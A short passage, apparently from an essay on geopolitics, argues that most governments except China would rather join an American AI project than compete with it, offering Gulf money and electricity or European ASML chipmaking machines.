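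Every government except China's would find it easier to join an American project than to compete with one. The Gulf states could offer money and electricity. European governments could offer ASML's chipmaking machines, which might get them better terms than a few billion euros would.
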